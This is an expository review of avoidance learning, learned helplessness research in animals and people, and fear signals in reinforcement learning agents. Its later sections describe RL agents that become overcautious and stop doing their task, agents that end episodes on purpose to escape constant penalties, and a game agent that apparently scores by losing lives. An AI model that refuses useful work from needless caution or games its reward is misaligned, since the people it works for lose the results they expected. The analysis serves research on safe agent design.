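*Absence of “Warm-Up” during Active Avoidance Learning in a Rat Model* explains that some computer models of avoidance use a similar combination. One part of the model, the critic, learns how good or bad each situation is, and another part, the actor, learns which responses lead to better situations. If such an agent always jumps in time, it never reaches the situation in which it used to receive the shock, so the critic has no new experience with which to correct the low value it gave that situation.

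Laboratory experiments may understate how completely avoidance can cut off evidence. Solomon's dogs kept receiving the signal, but Krypotos and colleagues point out that people with a phobia of spiders often stay away from any place where they might see one, so they avoid the cue as well as the harm. Ball and Gunaydin (2022) note in *Measuring maladaptive avoidance* that many laboratory tasks measure how well an animal or person avoids something truly unpleasant, whereas people with anxiety disorders avoid things that are safe.

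### Danger learned from other people

People can also acquire lasting avoidance from a warning or a film, without being harmed themselves. *Social threat learning transfers to decision making in humans* (Lindström, Golkar and colleagues, 2019) reports three experiments, with 120 people in total, on how such lessons affect later choices. Participants first learned that one of two neutral images was dangerous. Some received shocks with it, some watched a film of another person receiving them, and some were only told which image went with a shock.

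Karolinska Institutet's *Social threat learning influences our decisions* (2019) describes people who learned to fear one of two images through real shocks, films or spoken warnings. They then chose repeatedly between the images, trying to receive as few shocks as possible. The feared image was still the riskier choice for half of them, but was now the safer one for the other half. People continued to avoid it even when this brought them more shocks. The paper reports that films and spoken warnings influenced choices as strongly as real shocks did.

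People may keep avoiding the feared image partly because they lack evidence about it. Someone who keeps choosing the other image learns that it is risky, but not that the feared one is safer. A Pavlovian bias could produce the same choices by pushing people away from the feared image regardless of what they have learned about it.

Kang, Golkar and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Mechanisms Underlying the Impact of Pavlovian Observational Learning on Decision Making*, found some support for a bias. They scanned the brains of 44 people who watched videos of someone receiving shocks and then made similar choices themselves. A model that combined a Pavlovian value from the videos with values learned from the person's own choices explained their behaviour better than models that used only the values from their own choices. The videos influenced people more if their periaqueductal grey, the midbrain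 region that makes mice draw back from a drop, responded more strongly to unexpected events in the videos. A correlation in 44 people doesn't show that the region caused the bias.

The videos strongly influenced people's choices at first, but less so after the experimenters swapped the risks halfway through the task. So people can overcome a misleading lesson, at least when they have to keep choosing and receive the results. Learning that the cue no longer brings harm, known as extinction, may not be enough. In *The Transfer of Social Threat Learning to Decision Making*, Selbing, Sandberg and colleagues found that the effect on choices survives extinction.

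## Is learned helplessness learned, or is giving up the default?

Some dogs in Richard Solomon's laboratory kept jumping over a barrier long after the shocks had stopped, while others sat through shocks they could have ended by jumping. Two of Solomon's graduate students discovered the second behavior by accident in the 1960s, according to *From helplessness to controllability* (Baratta, Seligman and Maier, 2023). They had given dogs 64 pairings of a tone with an inescapable shock. Most of these dogs later failed to learn to escape shocks in a different box, which untreated dogs learned easily.

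Two newer students, Steven Maier and Martin Seligman, tried to explain the failure, which became known as learned helplessness. About fifty years later, they concluded that their explanation was backwards.

### The same shocks with and without control

Seligman and Maier's main experiment, published in 1967 and described again in their 1976 review, *Learned Helplessness*, used three groups of eight dogs. Dogs in the escapable group hung in a hammock and could end each shock by pressing a panel with their noses. The yoked group received shocks of the same number, length and pattern, but pressing the panel did nothing. The third group received no shocks. Because the escapable and yoked groups received identical shocks, any later difference between them had to come from whether the dogs could control the shocks.

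A day later, all the dogs went into a shuttle box, where they could end a shock by jumping over a barrier to the other side. Dogs in the escapable-shock and no-shock groups jumped readily, but six of the eight yoked dogs never escaped.

Maier and Seligman count about 150 dogs that went through inescapable shock between 1965 and 1969. Two thirds failed to learn to escape, compared with about 5 percent of several hundred untreated dogs. The other third escaped as efficiently as untreated dogs, and none fell in between. A typical helpless dog ran about frantically for 30 seconds during its first shock in the shuttle box, then lay down and whined until the shock ended by itself. Helpless dogs were physically able to jump, since they sometimes crossed the barrier between shocks, and a dog that had sat through every shock would often bound across when the experimenter opened the door on the far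 side.

### The original theory

In the original theory, an animal has control over a shock if at least one action changes the chance that the shock will end:

P(shock ends | action) ≠ P(shock ends | no action).

For the yoked dogs, the shock was equally likely to end whether or not they responded. Seligman and Maier proposed that the dogs learned this and expected it to remain true in the shuttle box. This expectation would make them try less and be slower to notice when an action worked. Untreated dogs usually learn to escape from one success, but about a third of the dogs that had received inescapable shocks escaped once, after sitting through the first three or four shocks, and then went back to taking them.

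Many psychologists at the time believed that animals learn responses, not facts about whether responses work. Some suggested that the yoked dogs had only learned to keep still. In 1970, Maier tested this by making the shocks depend on whether dogs kept still in the hammock. According to *Learned Helplessness at Fifty* (Maier and Seligman, 2016), these dogs had more reason than the yoked dogs to connect stillness with the shocks, but they also had control, and they later learned to jump without difficulty.

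Helplessness also carried over to other unpleasant situations. After inescapable shocks, mice were worse than others at swimming out of a flooded alley, and rats failed to leave a box where they had stopped finding food. But rats became helpless only when escape was fairly demanding. Shocked rats pressed a lever once or ran across a shuttle box about as readily as other rats, but failed when they had to press three times or run across and back.

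The theory had trouble explaining why helplessness could fade so quickly. Dogs given one session of inescapable shock were helpless a day later but normal after two days, although nothing had happened to change their expectations. The theory also didn't easily explain why inescapable shocks disturbed rats' sleep, reduced their appetite and made them learn new fears more strongly.

### The 2016 reversal

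Maier and Seligman now argue that passivity is an unlearned response to prolonged aversive events, and that animals learn when they have control. In their original theory, dogs that could not stop the shocks learned to be helpless, while dogs that could stop them stayed normal. In the new theory, the shocks push both groups toward passivity, and the second group is protected by learning that it has control.

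The evidence comes mainly from male rats. In these experiments, one rat can stop shocks to its tail by turning a wheel with its front paws, while its yoked partner receives the same shocks but can't stop them. Inescapable shocks strongly activate cells in the dorsal raphe nucleus, a small region of the brainstem, and these cells release serotonin into areas that control fear and escape. Baratta and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers prevented helplessness by destroying this region, or by quieting its serotonin cells during either the shocks or the later test. When researchers activated the cells with a drug and gave no shocks, rats later behaved as if they had received inescapable shocks. Helpless behaviour therefore doesn't require learning that shocks are uncontrollable.

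The raphe is too small to work out whether an action ended a shock, and it doesn't receive the touch and movement signals it would need. Almost all of its input from the cortex comes from the medial prefrontal cortex, which can inhibit the raphe's serotonin cells. In 2005, José Amat and his colleagues temporarily silenced this part of the cortex while rats received shocks. Rats that could end the shocks by turning a wheel still learned to do so, but having control no longer protected them from later helplessness. In a later experiment, the researchers used a drug to activate the same area during inescapable shocks, and those rats escaped well when they were later able to.

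| Shocks | Medial prefrontal cortex during shocks | Later escape |
|---|---|---|
| Escapable | Working normally | Good |
| Escapable | Silenced | Poor |
| Inescapable | Working normally | Poor |
| Inescapable | Silenced | Poor |
| Inescapable | Activated by a drug | Good |

A defender of the original theory could argue that silencing the cortex kept the rats from detecting that they had control, while activating it made them perceive control they didn't have. The results in the table alone don't rule this out, but the experiment that produced helplessness without any shocks is harder to explain this way.

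### How control protects against later shocks

Seligman and Maier found in 1967 that dogs that had first experienced escapable shocks did not become helpless after inescapable ones, an effect they called immunization. Amat, Paul and colleagues (2006), in *Previous Experience with Behavioral Control over Stress*, looked for its cause in the rat brain. Rats first received 100 shocks, about one a minute. Those with control had to turn the wheel further as they improved, up to four full turns. A week later, all the rats, seven or eight per group, received 100 inescapable shocks while the researchers measured serotonin in the raphe.

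In rats with no earlier shocks, serotonin rose sharply and stayed high. In rats that had previously had control over shocks, it rose only about as much as it normally does during escapable shocks, unless the researchers had silenced the medial prefrontal cortex during the first session. In separate tests of escape, silencing the cortex during either session removed the protection from earlier control. So did a drug that blocks protein production, but only when the researchers gave it around the time of the first session. The cortex therefore seems to store something about control and use it when shocks return.

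This protection can be broad and long-lasting. Rats that could control shocks in adolescence resisted the effects of inescapable shocks 56 days later. When rats competed for a warm spot on a cold floor a week after being shocked, those that had been able to control the shocks even held the spot longer than rats that had never been shocked.

Baratta and colleagues report that control protects male rats only if they learn to turn the wheel through a goal-directed system, which tracks whether an action causes an outcome, rather than through a habit system. Female rats turn the wheel just as well but rely more on habit, and control does not protect them. When researchers blocked one type of dopamine receptor in the females' prefrontal cortex, the females shifted toward goal-directed learning, and control then protected them. The theory had been based mostly on males, so it missed this large difference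 between the sexes.

### Is passivity really the default?

Dogs that became helpless ran about at first, so passivity isn't an animal's first response to a shock. It also doesn't develop in every animal. A third of the dogs never became helpless, and *Sex-Specific Brain Transcriptional Signatures in Human MDD* cites a study in which only 22 percent of mice did. Some of the animals that stayed active may have had earlier experience of control, or they may have differed from birth. "Default" is therefore best understood as a tendency that prolonged harm brings out. The tendency probably evolved long ago, because *Neuronal Dynamics Regulating Brain and Behavioral State Transitions* reports that inescapable shocks also make young zebrafish passive, through a circuit that includes the raphe.

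Control may not be the only protection against later passivity. The psychologists Robert Jackson and Thomas Minor argued that strong fear causes the passivity, and that rats with control are less afraid because they learn that ending a shock is followed by a period of safety. In support of this view, a light or tone at the end of each inescapable shock prevented rats' later failure to escape, even though it gave them no control. This result is compatible with unlearned passivity, but it suggests that learning when one is safe can also counteract it.

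Helplessness usually lasts two or three days, which matches a temporary change in the brain. Inescapable shocks make certain receptors in the raphe less sensitive for a few days, so its cells release too much serotonin even after minor stress. But dogs that went through several sessions of inescapable shock still failed to escape a week later, and rats that had four sessions soon after weaning failed at 90 days of age. A receptor change that lasts a few days can't explain those failures. Learning that nothing works may contribute to them, even if it isn't needed for the short-lived effect.

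### Does the reversal apply to people?

People can show similar behaviour. In a 1974 experiment by Donald Hiroto, some college students could stop a loud noise by pressing a button, others heard the same noise but could not stop it, and a third group heard no noise. All of them could then stop a noise by moving a hand from one side of a box to the other. Most students who had been unable to stop the first noise sat and listened to this one, while the other groups learned to stop it.

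Hiroto also told half of the students in each group that success in the second task depended on chance. These students tended to do poorly whether or not they had previously lacked control. In other experiments, students failed to escape noise after working on unsolvable problems that involved no shock or noise. Passivity caused by prolonged pain can't easily explain either result, and people's beliefs about the task seem to have mattered.

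One experiment used anagrams to measure whether people notice that their efforts work. The letters in every anagram were scrambled in the same order, so a student who noticed the pattern could solve the rest at once. Among students who were not depressed, those who had heard inescapable noise needed an average of 6.9 successes in a row to find the pattern, compared with 4.5 after escapable noise and 3.7 after no noise. Among depressed students, those who had heard no noise needed 7.1, while those who had heard escapable noise needed only 4.2, which fits the idea that control helps. But depressed students who had heard inescapable noise also did better than those who had heard none, needing 5.9, so control can't be the whole reason for the improvement.

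People also differ in how they explain failure, and *Learned Helplessness in Humans* (Abramson, Seligman and Teasdale, 1985; first published in 1978) revised the theory to account for this. Under the revised theory, a student who thinks "nobody can ever solve these" should stay helpless longer than one who blames a temporary problem. A student who thinks most problems are impossible should also give up on more kinds of task than one who blames a single puzzle. Later tests largely supported these predictions, according to Maier and Seligman (2016). *Causal Explanations as a Risk Factor for Depression* (Peterson and Seligman, 1984) also connected depressive symptoms with a habit of blaming bad events on lasting, wide-ranging causes in oneself.

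Default passivity doesn't explain why one person's helplessness spreads to more situations or lasts longer than another's after the same failure. The two accounts could be combined if how people explain a failure affects whether they expect control, and therefore whether the prefrontal cortex inhibits the raphe. The rat experiments don't test this, because they don't measure explanations.

Brain studies in people only partly support the rat model. *Controllability over stressor decreases responses in key threat-related brain areas* reports that control has a calming effect, as the model predicts. But *The ecology of human fear* describes a study in which people's medial prefrontal cortex became active when they were chased by a threat that was very hard to escape. The rat model predicts that this region responds most when the animal has control. The results don't necessarily conflict, because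 the region has several parts with different functions and researchers aren't sure which human area corresponds to the one in rats.

It is also unclear how far the serotonin findings apply to depression. Rats become helpless when the raphe releases too much serotonin, but many common antidepressants increase the serotonin between nerve cells. Yamamoto, Hirakata and Toda (2026), in *Neural signaling mechanisms in depression*, note that researchers still disagree about whether depressed people have abnormal serotonin levels. The drugs usually take weeks to work and may affect different parts of the brain differently, so their success doesn't refute the rat model.

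Baratta and colleagues nevertheless conclude that therapy should aim at "better thinking, not better habits", though they call the step from rats to therapy speculative. That step relies on treating a rat's ability to track the effects of its actions as the same kind of thinking that a therapist encourages. They also do not review studies of control in the human brain.

Tafet and Ortiz Alonso (2025), in *Learned helplessness and learned controllability*, still describe helplessness as learned. They don't present this as an objection to the newer theory, and they describe the raphe as responding at first to both escapable and inescapable shocks, as that theory requires. They mainly propose that training could teach people a sense of control, which might protect them against depression. Both theories allow for this, but they differ on whether the training would correct a false belief or strengthen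 a defence against an unlearned response.

### Fleeing too early and failing to flee

An inescapable shock can also make animals flee more readily. Ritter, Habusha and colleagues (2024), in *Prefrontal control of superior colliculus modulates innate escape behavior following adversity*, put male mice in an arena with a small robot beetle that moved erratically but never harmed them. Twenty then received an unexpected, inescapable shock to their feet, while 13 spent the same time in the shock box without being shocked. The mice met the beetle again 7 and 21 days later.

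After the shock, mice fled from the beetle more often than before and more often than unshocked mice, even 21 days later. They also began to flee when the beetle was further away, but only if they could see it coming. The evidence for this is weaker, because the difference in how the two groups changed over time was not quite statistically significant. In signal detection terms, the shock seems to have lowered the mice's threshold for fleeing, which led to more false alarms.

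Helplessness is a different failure from overgeneralized fear. A dog lying on an electrified floor has detected the danger but doesn't do what would end it. The same animal could have both problems, because helpless rats can still make a simple dash across a box, and fleeing from a beetle is also a quick, innate response. Helpless rats fail when escape takes more effort or is harder to learn.

The effects also differ in how long they last and in the role of the medial prefrontal cortex. The change in fleeing lasted at least three weeks, while helplessness usually lasts two or three days. Ritter and colleagues prevented the change in fleeing by inhibiting certain cells in the medial prefrontal cortex during the shock. In rats, silencing this region during inescapable shocks didn't prevent helplessness. The region therefore doesn't simply protect animals from the effects of stress, and different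 cells within it may have opposite effects.

The mice that met the beetle had received either an inescapable shock or none, so the comparison can't show whether their lack of control over the shock mattered. It may not have, since Baratta and colleagues report that both escapable and inescapable shocks strengthen rats' responses to innate threats. Giving animals one kind of shock or the other, then testing each animal both with the beetle and in a shuttle box, would show whether control prevents helplessness but still leaves them quicker to flee.

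### How helplessness differs from phobic avoidance

Like a person who avoids every spider, a helpless dog misses chances to learn, so it doesn't find out that it can now escape by jumping. But the danger it faces is real, and its problem is too little avoidance. Helplessness therefore isn't overcaution, though both can follow from the same bad experience.

Helpless dogs can also fail to learn from a successful escape, since some escaped once and then gave up again. More opportunities to escape may therefore not be enough unless the dogs succeed several times in a row. An experimenter can correct needless avoidance by keeping a dog from jumping, but has to get a helpless dog to jump, probably more than once.

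## What goes wrong when an agent is given a fear signal?

Some artificial agents learn to avoid a disaster, then forget about it and run into it again, unlike Solomon's dogs, which kept avoiding shocks that no longer came. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018) proposes a remedy that the team first described in 2016. Their agent learns to recognize situations that come shortly before a disaster and receives a penalty for entering them. This kind of fear signal can stop an agent from repeating its mistakes, but a badly designed one can keep the agent from reaching its goal or even drive it into the disaster.

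### Why agents forget disasters

Lipton and colleagues studied deep Q-networks, agents that use a neural network to estimate the value of each action. The network trains on a store of past experiences. Once an agent has learned to stay away from a cliff, new experiences gradually replace its old falls in the store. Even if the store kept everything, falls would become a tiny share of the training data. The network's estimates for the cliff edge can then drift, and nothing corrects them until the agent falls again. A larger penalty for falling doesn't solve this, because the agent forgets the penalty along with the fall.

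A simple game called Adventure Seeker shows the problem. A player stands on a hill that slopes upward to the right, at a position between 0 and 1. Each turn, the player moves 0.01 to the left or right, plus random noise, and receives a reward equal to its position. The episode ends if the player falls off either end. The best policy is to climb nearly to the top and step back whenever the player gets too close to the edge. A deep Q-network quickly learned a good policy, but as training continued, it began to move right all the time and fell off.

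### How intrinsic fear works

Intrinsic fear adds a second neural network, the fear model, which estimates the probability that each situation will lead to a catastrophe within a set number of steps, called the fear radius. When a catastrophe happens, the algorithm puts the situations within the fear radius into a danger buffer and the earlier ones from that episode into a safe buffer. The fear model trains on equal numbers of examples from the two buffers. The danger buffer keeps its contents, so the model continues to train on old catastrophes however long the agent has avoided new ones.

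An ordinary Q-learning agent adjusts its estimate for an action toward a target, which is the reward r plus the discounted value of the best action in the next situation, s′. Intrinsic fear subtracts a penalty from this target:

r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′).

The fear factor λ sets the size of the penalty. If the episode ends, the target is r − λ. Lipton and colleagues raised the penalty gradually from zero because this made training more stable.

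Training on equal numbers of dangerous and safe examples inflates F. Suppose 1 percent of the situations an agent meets come just before a catastrophe, and one situation carries exactly this average risk. That situation makes up the same share of the dangerous examples as of the safe ones, so a well-trained F gives it 0.5, although the real chance of a catastrophe is 1 percent. F therefore measures how much a situation resembles past danger more than how likely a catastrophe is.

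F also depends on how skilled the agent was when it had its accidents. A beginner may fall off a bridge that it could later cross safely. If the agent keeps crossing, its successes enter the safe buffer and F declines, but if it stays away, F gets no new evidence.

### Results in games

In Adventure Seeker, Lipton and colleagues used a fear radius of 5 steps and a fear factor of 40. All agents with intrinsic fear stopped falling off within 14 runs, while ordinary agents kept falling. Replaying catastrophes more often during training, without a fear model, did not help.

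In Cart-Pole, an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. With a short fear radius, some agents survived for millions of steps while others failed repeatedly. In the unsuccessful runs, the fear signal F rose above zero only in the last five moves before a failure, too late to save the pole. In the successful runs, F was often between 0.1 and 0.5, which probably helped the agent tell mild danger from certain disaster. Lipton and colleagues settled on a radius of 20. To be useful, a fear signal therefore has to start some distance before a disaster, but a wider radius also puts more harmless situations into the danger buffer.

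The researchers then tested three Atari games with a fear radius of 5 and a much smaller fear factor of 0.5, counting each lost life as a catastrophe. In Asteroids, agents with intrinsic fear scored higher and died less often than ordinary agents. In Seaquest, they scored higher but died about as often, perhaps because they had found a way to score points by losing lives.

The largest improvement came in Freeway, where a chicken scores only by crossing a busy road. An ordinary agent that explored at random scored nothing in a few thousand episodes, but the agent with intrinsic fear learned quickly. Collisions are much more common than successful crossings, so the fear penalty probably gave the agent something to learn from before its first success. The result also shows that an agent with fear can still reach a goal on the far side of danger, at least when the fear factor is small.

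### What the guarantee promises

Subtracting a penalty changes what the agent is trying to maximize, so it could make the agent worse at its task. Lipton and colleagues proved a limit on this loss. Suppose all rewards are between 0 and 1, and the best policy spends at most a fraction ε of its time in danger states, meaning situations within the fear radius of a catastrophe. Then

average reward with fear ≥ best possible average reward − λε.

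The bound holds because an agent that followed the original best policy would lose at most λε per step to fear penalties. The policy that is best under fear must do at least as well after penalties. Removing the penalties cannot lower its reward, so its real reward is at most λε per step below that of the original best policy.

The guarantee is useful only if λε is small. With the fear factor of 40 from Adventure Seeker, λε reaches 1 when the best policy spends 2.5 percent of its time in danger states. An agent can earn at most 1 per step, so the guarantee then puts no meaningful limit on the loss. With a fear factor of 0.5, the same 2.5 percent would limit the loss to 0.0125.

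The loss can be real when the only route to a goal passes near danger. Imagine a robot that earns 0.9 per step on average by making deliveries, or 0.2 by staying at its charging station. The delivery route runs past a stairwell, where the robot spends 5 percent of its time. It no longer falls, but F is still 1 beside the stairs because of falls early in training. After fear penalties, deliveries seem to be worth

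0.9 − 0.05λ

per step. Once λ exceeds 14, the robot does better by this measure if it stays at the station, and it loses 0.7 per step in real reward. The guarantee allows a loss of exactly 0.7 at λ = 14, so no tighter limit could hold in general. With λ at 40, deliveries seem to be worth −1.1 per step.

This guarantee also assumes that F is accurate. A second theorem shows that the loss from errors in F shrinks as the number of training examples grows, but it sets only a weak limit on F's error. That limit is more than 3,200 times the complexity of the fear model (its VC dimension) divided by the number of examples. For a complexity of 1,000, the limit would stay above 100 percent until F had trained on more than 3.2 million examples. Both theorems concern the best policy under fear, and neither ensures that an agent will find it.

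### How close a resemblance should trigger fear?

An agent trained with intrinsic fear still needs some catastrophes to learn from. Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, tried to teach an agent fear from examples instead, much as a parent warns a child. They tested it in Sidewalk, a simulated street scene where the agent has to find a goal but sees only part of the scene. Certain wrong moves end the episode with no penalty, so the agent learns nothing from "death" itself. An episode lasts up to 150 steps, and the reward for reaching the goal is at most 1 and shrinks with each step.

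The researchers trained a memory network on 38 short image sequences showing an approach to the danger and 38 that did not. During the task, the network compared the agent's latest three views with these examples and estimated the probability that the agent was heading into danger. The agent received a fear penalty only if this probability exceeded a threshold. At a threshold of 0.25, a loose resemblance to the dangerous sequences was enough to trigger the penalty, while at 0.95 the resemblance had to be very close.

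For comparison, one agent had no fear signal and another had an older version that responded to single images and had no threshold. All these agents learned online, by acting in the environment. The table gives averages over five runs of 1,000 episodes and the spread between runs. It also includes a published result for an offline agent that learned with the help of an already optimal policy.

| Agent | Steps per episode | Fear penalty per episode | Task reward | Highest task reward |
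|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fear | 115.1 ± 7.7 | 0 | 0 | not given |
| Single images, no threshold | 60.8 ± 18.5 | −29.6 ± 9.1 | 0.000 ± 0.001 | 0.028 |
| Low threshold (0.25) | 128.7 ± 9.1 | −6.2 ± 1.3 | 0.001 ± 0.002 | 0.057 |
| Middle threshold (0.60) | 135.4 ± 10.9 | −3.6 ± 3.8 | 0.000 ± 0.001 | 0.026 |
| High threshold (0.95) | 108.0 ± 6.5 | −9.5 ± 4.5 | 0.001 ± 0.003 | 0.082 |
| Offline agent | not applicable | not applicable | 0.769 ± 0.060 | 0.820 |

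None of the online agents solved the task. The agent without fear also failed, so the experiment can't show that fear reduced task reward. Sanchez and colleagues conclude that a higher threshold made the agent more likely to find the goal, but the low and high thresholds produced the same average reward. The high threshold produced the best single score, but that score was only about a tenth of the offline agent's.

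The effect on survival was clearer. Agents with low and middle thresholds lasted longer than the agent without fear. According to the paper's table and one passage in its text, episodes were longest with the middle threshold, at 135 steps compared with 129 for the low one. According to another passage, they were longest with the low threshold. The difference is smaller than the spread between runs at either threshold, so it may be due to chance.

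Agents with the high threshold survived no longer than the agent without fear, and they incurred higher total penalties than those with lower thresholds. The warning may have come too late for them to turn back, as it did in Cart-Pole with a short fear radius.

Sanchez and colleagues compare the low threshold to generalized anxiety disorder, citing a theory that patients store irrelevant features of a threat and so feel constantly at risk. In one run with the low threshold, the agent moved to a place where nothing resembled danger, which looks like overcaution. The comparison with the disorder is loose, though, because a lower threshold makes an agent react to weaker resemblances without changing how strongly it responds to each one, whereas patients in the ring experiments had shallower generalization gradients.

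### When fear never switches off

The agent without a threshold lasted 61 steps on average, about half as long as the agent with no fear. Its fear signal was always at least slightly active, so it received a penalty at every step. Sanchez and colleagues explain that these penalties added up for as long as the agent survived, so its best option was to end the episode by walking into the danger. Their figures imply an average penalty of about 0.49 per step in a task where reaching the goal is worth at most 1, though they call the constant penalty small.

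Even a much smaller constant penalty can have this effect. Suppose an agent pays 0.1 per step and its discount factor is 0.99. Living on forever then costs

0.1 + 0.1 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.99² + … = 0.1 / (1 − 0.99) = 10.

If the agent can end the episode immediately at no cost, it should head for a goal worth 1 only if the discounted reward is greater than the penalties it pays on the way. For a goal n steps away, the difference is

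0.99ⁿ − 10(1 − 0.99ⁿ) = 11 × 0.99ⁿ − 10.

This is about 0.05 for a goal nine steps away and about −0.05 for one ten steps away. The agent therefore does better by dying than by reaching a goal more than nine steps away. At 0.49 per step, the limit falls to two steps.

The same penalty would be harmless if the agent had no way out except reaching the goal, since it would only make the agent hurry. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) gives a general version of this result. If death means receiving zero reward from then on, an agent seeks death when its rewards in life are negative and avoids it when they are positive. The paper also notes that the strength of an agent's drive to preserve itself therefore depends on the range of its rewards.

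One solution is to add a penalty for dying. In the example, a penalty above 10 would always make staying alive the better choice. A smaller penalty is enough if the agent can reach the goal. From 30 steps away, a penalty of about 1.9 would make going to the goal better than dying.

In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) studied how large such a penalty has to be. In their simplest example, the agent loses 1 point per move, a safe goal is two moves away and an unsafe end state is one move away. If entering the unsafe state loses the agent no more points than any other move, the best policy is to go there. A penalty greater than 2 points makes the safe goal the better choice. The penalty has to be larger when the agent's actions are less reliable, because the agent may get stuck on the way to the goal and keep losing points. But the designer or the agent has to be able to tell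 which end states are unsafe, and in Sidewalk the agent had no signal to distinguish them.

Intrinsic fear includes a penalty of λ for dying, but this may not be enough to deter the agent from dying if F never drops to zero. If F stays at a background level f, the discounted fear penalties for staying alive add up to λf / (1 − γ), which is more than λ whenever f is greater than 1 − γ. With a discount factor of 0.99, a background fear just above 1 percent would make the penalty for living larger than the penalty for dying, whatever the fear factor, unless rewards from the task made up the difference. Adventure Seeker gives a reward at every step, which may be one reason the agents there survived.

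Constant fear can also fail to make an agent safer. In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) studied agents that estimated future harm separately from reward. The agents tended to underestimate harm, because an agent that picks the action with the lowest estimated harm often picks one whose estimate is too low by chance. To correct for this, Gao and colleagues gave the agents a memory of unsafe situations, which raised the estimated harm in similar ones. When they instead raised the estimate by a constant 3, 5 or 15 in every situation, the agents performed worse at their tasks, and the constant of 5 led to more safety violations than the constant of 3. A likely reason is that a constant makes everything seem more harmful without indicating which action is safer.

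### Do other fear-inspired agents perform worse?

Some agents become slower when researchers make them more fearful. *Of Mice and Machines* (Han, Espinosa and colleagues, 2025) compared eight mice with artificial agents that had to cross an arena while a robot "predator" chased them. The mice reached the goal without being caught 86 percent of the time, and a standard agent about 80 percent. But the agent took direct routes close to the predator, while the mice kept near the walls and often waited at the entrance.

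Han and colleagues then made the penalty for being caught 200 times larger and added a second penalty for situations in which the agent's value estimates varied widely between actions. This variation rose sharply when the predator appeared or came closer. The new agent waited near the entrance in about 32 percent of episodes, compared with 28 percent for mice and none for the standard agent. Its episodes lasted about 14 steps on average, twice the standard agent's 7 and nearly the same as for mice.

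The researchers judged the new agent by how closely its movements resembled those of mice, so it's unclear whether the longer trips made it safer. The averages also leave out episodes shorter than 5 steps or longer than 50, so they would not have included an agent frozen at the entrance. Han and colleagues warn that a larger penalty for varied estimates may make the agent too cautious. Training was unstable, and the mouse-like caution appeared only with particular settings.

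In driving simulations, by contrast, fear has improved both safety and task performance. In *Brain-SAD*, Rong, Yin and colleagues (2026) criticize an earlier fear-based driving agent, FNI-RL, for basing its fear only on the current situation. Such an agent may respond the same way whether a neighbouring car is about to turn or drive straight on. Their agent predicts how traffic will develop after an action and bases its fear on that prediction. Mild fear is added as a penalty in the agent's ordinary planning, while strong fear switches control to a separate emergency policy.

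The researchers tested the ordinary planning policy with and without its fear cost at two simulated intersections. Removing the fear cost lowered the average reward from 99.3 to 88.4 at the simpler intersection and from 87.8 to 82.2 at the busier one. The share of episodes without a collision fell from 97.8 to 96.7 percent at the simpler intersection and from 97.3 to 93.6 percent at the busier one. The car was no slower with the fear cost. It finished in 30.0 seconds at the simpler intersection, compared with 31.6 without the fear cost, and in 29.8 seconds at the busier one either way.

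Another driving agent, SAGE, did give up a little speed (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026, *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*). SAGE calculates fear from the predicted chance of a crash or other violation and the uncertainty of its predictions. When fear exceeds a threshold, an expert policy takes control, and the agent learns from the expert's actions. The threshold drops when the agent's predictions have recently been wrong, so the expert takes over more readily in unfamiliar conditions.

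Hu and colleagues tested the agents on 100 traffic scenarios not used in training, both as recorded and with other cars behaving more dangerously. The table compares SAGE with FNI-RL and with SAC, a standard method without a fear signal.

| Agent | Success, normal traffic | Speed, normal traffic | Success, dangerous traffic | Collisions, dangerous traffic | Speed, dangerous traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
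| SAC (no fear) | 71.0% | 9.26 m/s | 46.8% | 43.8% | 8.38 m/s |
| FNI-RL | 83.8% | 8.87 m/s | 63.8% | 29.0% | 8.07 m/s |
| SAGE | 88.4% | 8.79 m/s | 79.6% | 13.2% | 7.94 m/s |

SAGE was about 5 percent slower than SAC but succeeded far more often. Some of this improvement may come from the expert's lessons rather than from fear. But FNI-RL also did much better than SAC, so even the simpler kind of fear that Rong and colleagues criticize can be useful. Fear conflicts less with task performance in driving than in the stairwell example, because a crash usually ends the trip and avoiding crashes therefore helps the car complete more trips.

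Handing control to an expert also lets SAGE go through frightening situations and learn how to handle them, unlike the fox that walks past burrows. In tests with a real wheeled robot, the expert usually stopped the robot abruptly when an obstacle cut across its path. After repeated practice, the robot learned to steer behind the obstacle instead. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the fear signal can be wrong in very unusual conditions, which may cause the expert to intervene late or unnecessarily, and that relying on an expert may make the agent more cautious early in training.

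## How do penalties and risk limits stop an agent from learning?

An agent can stop doing its task because a learned fear signal is wrong about where danger lies, but also because its designers penalize or limit harm that they measure correctly. The simulated robot hand that was allowed to drop its pen only once in a hundred attempts, for example, ended up motionless even though it had an accurate count of its drops.

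When an agent does nothing, that may be the best policy its safety requirement allows, because every useful action would violate the requirement. Designers can then get the agent to act only by loosening the requirement. But training may instead have failed to find a policy that is both safe and useful, in which case designers can keep the requirement and change the training. To show that training is at fault, they can find another policy that meets the same requirement and earns more reward.

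### A limit on harm

In constrained reinforcement learning, an agent collects costs as well as rewards. A robot might receive one unit of cost for each moment it spends in a hazardous area. The agent has to find the policy π that

maximizes J(π) while keeping J_c(π) ≤ d,

where J is the average return, J_c is the average total cost and d is the limit.

Suppose a delivery robot has a cost limit of 20 and three choices.

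| Choice | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fast route | 16 | 60 |
| Careful route | 10 | 20 |
| Stay at the charging station | 0 | 0 |

The careful route is the best choice within the limit. To make the robot choose it, a designer could subtract a fixed penalty λ for each unit of harm. The fast route would then be worth 16 − 60λ, the careful route 10 − 20λ and staying 0. The robot chooses the careful route only if λ is between 0.15 and 0.5. With a smaller penalty it takes the fast route, and with a larger one it never leaves the station, even though the limit permits the careful route. The designer can't work out the right range without already knowing how much reward good policies earn and how much harm they do.

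If the limit were zero, staying at the station would be the only permitted choice, and no training method could do better.

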